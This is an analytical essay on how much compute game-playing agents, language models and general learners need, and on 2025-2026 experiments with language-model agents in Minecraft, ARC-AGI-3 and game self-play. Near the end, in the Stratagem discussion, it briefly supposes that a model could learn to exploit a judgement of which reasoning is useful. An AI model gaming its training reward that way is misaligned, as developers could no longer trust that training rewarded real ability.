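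The speed of generation depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. H100-equivalents count only arithmetic, and Epoch AI cautions that they are less accurate for such work. It found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, so newer hardware is better suited to generation than its arithmetic speed suggests. The estimate of 19 million H100s for this candidate may therefore be too high for recent chips. If generation became 1.8 times faster per H100-equivalent, the run would need about 14 million.

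Simulated worlds can run on separate chips too, since nothing that happens in one affects the others. Handwritten simulators need ordinary processors or graphics hardware, while world models, like language models, need chips that can generate output quickly. A learner with 10 billion parameters fits on a few chips, so its copies have little data to exchange.

| Candidate | H100-equivalents | H100s that hold one copy in training | Ordinary processors | Links between sites |
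|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 separate game players | 11 million | 1 | Very many | Hardly any |
| Language model trained on text | 11 million | 6,000 | Few | Very fast |
| Language model trained on tasks | 14 to 19 million | 200 or more | Many | Modest |
| General learner | 11 million | A few to 200 | Few with world models, many with handwritten simulators | Modest |

The separate game players could start first on existing hardware. Each agent's share of the budget is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 360 H100s 270 days. That many chips would fit in almost any data centre and have a failure only about every six days. The agents don't have to train at the same time. Colossus 2 could train about 3,100 of them in 270 days if it had enough processors to run the games, and the developer could use better chips and methods for the next batch. A single network that learned all 30,000 games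 would lose much of this advantage.

The other three candidates each produce one system, so they need the full number of chips at once, and no developer had that many in late 2026. Pretraining needs fewer chips than training on tasks, but it still requires several very large sites with fast links between them, which are unlikely to exist before 2028. Until then, a developer with sole use of Colossus 2 could pretrain a model using a tenth of the reference budget.

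## Does one kind of run make the others unnecessary?

A developer doesn't have to choose between two runs if one also provides what the developer wanted from the other. A language model that played unfamiliar games well would leave little reason to train a separate game player. If practice at games made a language model better at mathematics, the developer could add games to the model's training. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested both possibilities. The evidence that language models can play games is stronger than the evidence that games improve their reasoning.

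### Four agents in Minecraft

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind. The researchers placed four copies of a general coding agent, which runs on the language model Gemini 4 Argon, in a newly generated Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon. Defeating it is the nearest thing Minecraft has to an ending. A player has to make iron tools, build a portal to an underworld called the Nether, collect rare materials there, and find an underground stronghold with a second portal, which leads to the dragon.

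Each agent played by writing short JavaScript programs, for example to walk somewhere and mine all the iron ore nearby, instead of looking at the screen and pressing keys. It ran the programs through Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft players. Mineflayer returned text with the player's position, health and inventory, or an error message, and the agent wrote its next program. The instructions contained one paragraph about the goal and no strategy. The agents used the game's chat to divide up the work and kept shared notes.

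The agents opened the portal to the Nether after 1 hour 42 minutes. Bringing back the blaze powder they needed took over six hours, partly because one agent burned to death while carrying twelve units of it. To find the stronghold, an agent threw magical eyes, which fly towards it, from two different places and calculated where their paths crossed. The calculated position was 43 metres off, at a distance of 1.3 km.

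The fight with the dragon took slightly more than half the run, partly because crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing it. About 21 hours in, one agent worked out that the agents could stack dirt beside the pillars to climb up and punch the crystals. The dragon died after 27 hours 14 minutes. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The team was faster than a typical human player working alone, who takes 45 hours to finish the game, but far slower than the speedrun record for a random world, which is under seven minutes.

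The four players processed about 1.35 billion input tokens, 91% of them from a cache, and generated 16 million. Faldor and colleagues put the cost at about $520 at Google's introductory prices, or $1,040 at its standard ones. Including the agent that monitored the game and a day of activity after the win, the session cost $810 at introductory prices or $1,620 at standard ones.

Faldor and colleagues list several limits:

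- Mineflayer tells the agents exactly which blocks surround them, including blocks hidden behind rock, and reveals the dragon's internal state. An added plugin also plans walking routes.
- On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player.
- The result comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how often the agents would succeed.
- Argon already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data.

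The last point matters most here. The run shows that a language model can turn what it has read into more than a day of coordinated work, but not that it could learn a game nobody had written about.

Argon may not be special in this respect. Faldor and colleagues mention recent reports that two hobby projects had killed the dragon with more help. In one, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 played on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made tools. The other used a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty.

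Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, gave GPT-6 Astra images of the game, structured data and a searchable store of everything it had seen and done. It mined a diamond from scratch in every attempt and reached 16 of 24 milestones on the way to the dragon, compared with an average of 12.7 for the best alternative memory system. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether using images caused the missed milestones.

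### Games without instructions

Prior knowledge helps much less in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with how many people needed in the same games. People can solve all the games, but they often waste moves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

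Scores rose very quickly in 2026. GPT-5.5 managed 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then received two very different scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here:

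| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what they keep from Astra's earlier moves. The Standard harness keeps whatever notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning, and it compresses the conversation when it gets too long.

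OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this matters. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later scores for Astra support the same conclusion.

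Lost reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. With reasoning turned off, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. Much of the gap presumably comes from how the adapter preserves the game's history.

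ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, a policy it defended in its reply to OpenAI, as reported by The Decoder. On that harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. The widely repeated jump from 7.8% to 99.9% combines scores from the two harnesses. But the adapter score is more relevant to a developer deciding whether it needs a separate game-playing agent, because it measures what a language model can do with its normal memory.

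With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. It learned the rules during play, without any change to its parameters. DeepMind had trained its Adaptive Agent specifically to learn this way. In the Standard harness, Astra kept track of the rules in its own shorthand. The main advantage expected of a general learner was the ability to pick up new tasks by trying them, and a language model can now do this in at least one kind of world.

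That world is very simple. The harness converts each frame to text for the model, the game pauses until the model moves, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize says the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world and doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. Any developer can also practise on the 25 public games.

### Screens and reaction times

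The way a model receives a game can matter as much as the game itself. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the full, nine-floor version of Craftax. Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when given the world as a grid of text symbols, 3.7% when given pictures, and 0.3% when given the game's own text descriptions. Each figure averages only five episodes. Astra reached 51.4% with the grid in a single exploratory episode.

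A model can manage with images when the game waits for the player to move. According to OpenAI, Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using images alone. It also won a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* reports that one of Google's Gemini models had earlier taken more than 813 hours to finish *Pokémon Blue*.

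Fast games are harder for a language model because they leave it little time to generate text. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times a second. At that rate, a language model that generates 50 tokens a second could write only six or seven tokens per action, which may be enough to name the action but not to think about it.

Writing programs gets around part of the problem. In the Minecraft run, the typical program ran for 33.5 seconds, during which the agent didn't have to react to anything itself. But each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, it stood exposed to monsters while the model read the results and wrote the next program. This may help explain why monsters caused most of the 605 deaths.

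Elon Musk proposed a much more demanding test in November 2025, when he challenged T1, the world champions at *League of Legends*, to a match against xAI's Grok 5 in 2026. *League of Legends* is a fast team game similar to Dota 2. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, Grok would have to watch a monitor through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and couldn't react or click faster than a professional player. T1 accepted, and its star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said he believed his team could win.

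Nobody had confirmed a date by April 2026, and there is no known report of a match since. *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* (Allan, 2026) was still discussing a new version called Grok 4.7 on 22 September, which suggests that xAI hadn't released Grok 5 by then.

Even if Grok won, its ability might not have come from language. PC Gamer cites a Business Insider investigation in which employees described a "war room" at xAI dedicated to teaching Grok the game. If the company trained Grok extensively on *League of Legends*, a victory would show that one network can be both a language model and a specialist player. That would be an important result, but the developer would still have needed to do the specialist training.

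### Does playing games improve reasoning?

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of transfer in the other direction. It trained small language models by self-play on three text games: noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and three-card Kuhn poker. Reward depended only on winning or losing. The models then took eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general subjects. For comparison, other copies of the same models learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

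| Model | Average before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, which haven't had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. They improved by 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had some of that training and gained 2 points or less. The DeepSeek model's higher starting score doesn't explain the difference, because self-play removed only about 4% of its errors, compared with 16% of the smallest base model's.

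Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's average to 43.4%, achieving most of the gain from training on all three games. A three-card game can hardly contain much mathematics that wasn't already in the model's pretraining text. Self-play more likely taught the base models to use abilities they already had, such as working through cases one at a time. Liu and colleagues found this habit in 72% of the game records late in training and in 71% of the mathematics solutions. They used another language model to identify it, so the percentages are approximate.

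Other controls show that the quality of practice mattered. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse, even though it still received rewards. Training against a fixed language model helped until the learner found ways to exploit that opponent, and then progress stopped. Self-play avoided this because the opponent kept improving too.

These controls don't show whether games are better practice than mathematics itself. Creus Castanyer and colleagues made that comparison with a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems, each for 100 updates with the same method. All three copies and the original model then attempted 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of logic, algebra, geometry and similar puzzles.

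| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Games beat mathematics by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. The interval allows for luck in the choice of test problems, but not for luck in training, since there was only one trained model of each kind. A second set of runs could reverse the order. The comparison also favours games in one respect. With 32 tasks per update, the model would have returned to each mathematics problem about 32 times, while a game can generate a new level on every visit. (A developer might fairly reply that this is exactly why games are useful.)

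Reasoning Gym also includes games and other puzzles that resemble the training tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe the changes as inconclusive on two tests that are closer to the work customers pay for: MathArena, which uses mathematics competitions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repair.

Results from other games are similarly mixed. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports that training on seven kinds of logic puzzle raised a model's average on mathematics tests from 44.5% to 48.2%. On one 30-problem competition, the score rose from 13% to 20%, which is only two more correct answers. Training only on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house, slightly lowered the average.

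The method of training may matter more than the game. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), a language model that can also process images improved by 12.3% overall after reinforcement learning on simple arcade games, while supervised training on data from the games lowered its performance by 1.9%. Imitation also made DeepSeek's model worse in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Adding recordings of play to a language model's training could therefore damage its reasoning, even if learning the same games by trial and error would help.

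*Stratagem* (2026) suggests that transfer is unreliable because training that rewards only winning reinforces a trick that works in one game as strongly as a method that would work anywhere. It proposes giving extra weight to attempts whose reasoning looks useful outside the game. This could improve transfer, but training would then depend on a judgement about which reasoning is useful, and the model could learn to exploit that judgement.

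All the models with published sizes in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Models that had already learned to reason gained little, which suggests that frontier models, with far more of that training, may not benefit much either. Liu and colleagues chose to train for 400 updates after analysing when training converged, so longer runs on the same three simple games would probably have added little. Models might learn more from a larger set of games, but no published result shows how transfer to reasoning changes when game training uses thousands of times more compute.

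### What is left for the other runs

Language models are getting better at slow games as the models improve in general. A larger and newer Qwen model beat a smaller one on 270 of GlyphBench's 303 standard tasks without training on the benchmark, and finished in about a third as many turns. If this continues, a developer gets better game playing without paying for a separate run. The main qualification is that people still have to connect the model to each game. Luo and colleagues conclude from their survey that broad pretraining lets a model use more kinds of interface, but doesn't remove the structure specific to each game.

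Specialists still make sense when a task has to be fast or comes up very often. Suppose Argon has a trillion active parameters, which is only an assumption. The four Minecraft players processed about 140 million tokens that weren't in the cache:

2 × 10^12 FLOP × 1.4 × 10^8 tokens ≈ 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP

Four copies of a network the size of OpenAI Five's could act for the same 27 hours on about 10^15 FLOP, about 300,000 times less than the language model. If such a network could learn to beat the dragon with the compute that OpenAI Five's updates took, about 240 playthroughs would save as much compute as its training used. The language model requires far less computation for a few attempts, but the specialized network requires far less for thousands, and it also reacts in time.

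However, this is an argument for small runs. Training a specialist on the scale of AlphaStar takes a millionth of the reference budget, so a developer could train one whenever a customer needed it. A language model might write most of the code. Using 10^29 FLOP on games alone would be justified only if training on thousands of them produced an ability that neither a language model nor a set of specialists had. So far, NitroGen and Game-TARS have shown transfer mainly to other games.

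Games could still have a place in training a language model. They have built-in scores and can generate new levels endlessly, which would help with the shortage of tasks for reinforcement learning. GlyphBench's standard tasks suit this purpose because none lasts longer than 512 steps and all use the same range of scores. Even 1% of the reference budget would be 10^27 FLOP, or 10,000 times what DeepMind used for AlphaStar. The developer could therefore include more game training than anyone has done and still have 99% of the compute for other things. The evidence that this would improve the model's reasoning is weak so far, but a developer could test it with far less compute.

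The general learner is harder to replace. ARC-AGI-3 weakens the claim that only a learner trained on experience can master unfamiliar tasks, but it has no crowded rooms, moving bodies or other people, and Gemini still needed game training before it did well in SIMA 2's worlds. Success at puzzles that people can solve also doesn't show whether a system can discover what no person knows, which is Silver's main hope. Even so, a developer could start from a language model, as Google DeepMind did with SIMA 2, unless there was evidence that human knowledge was limiting the learner.
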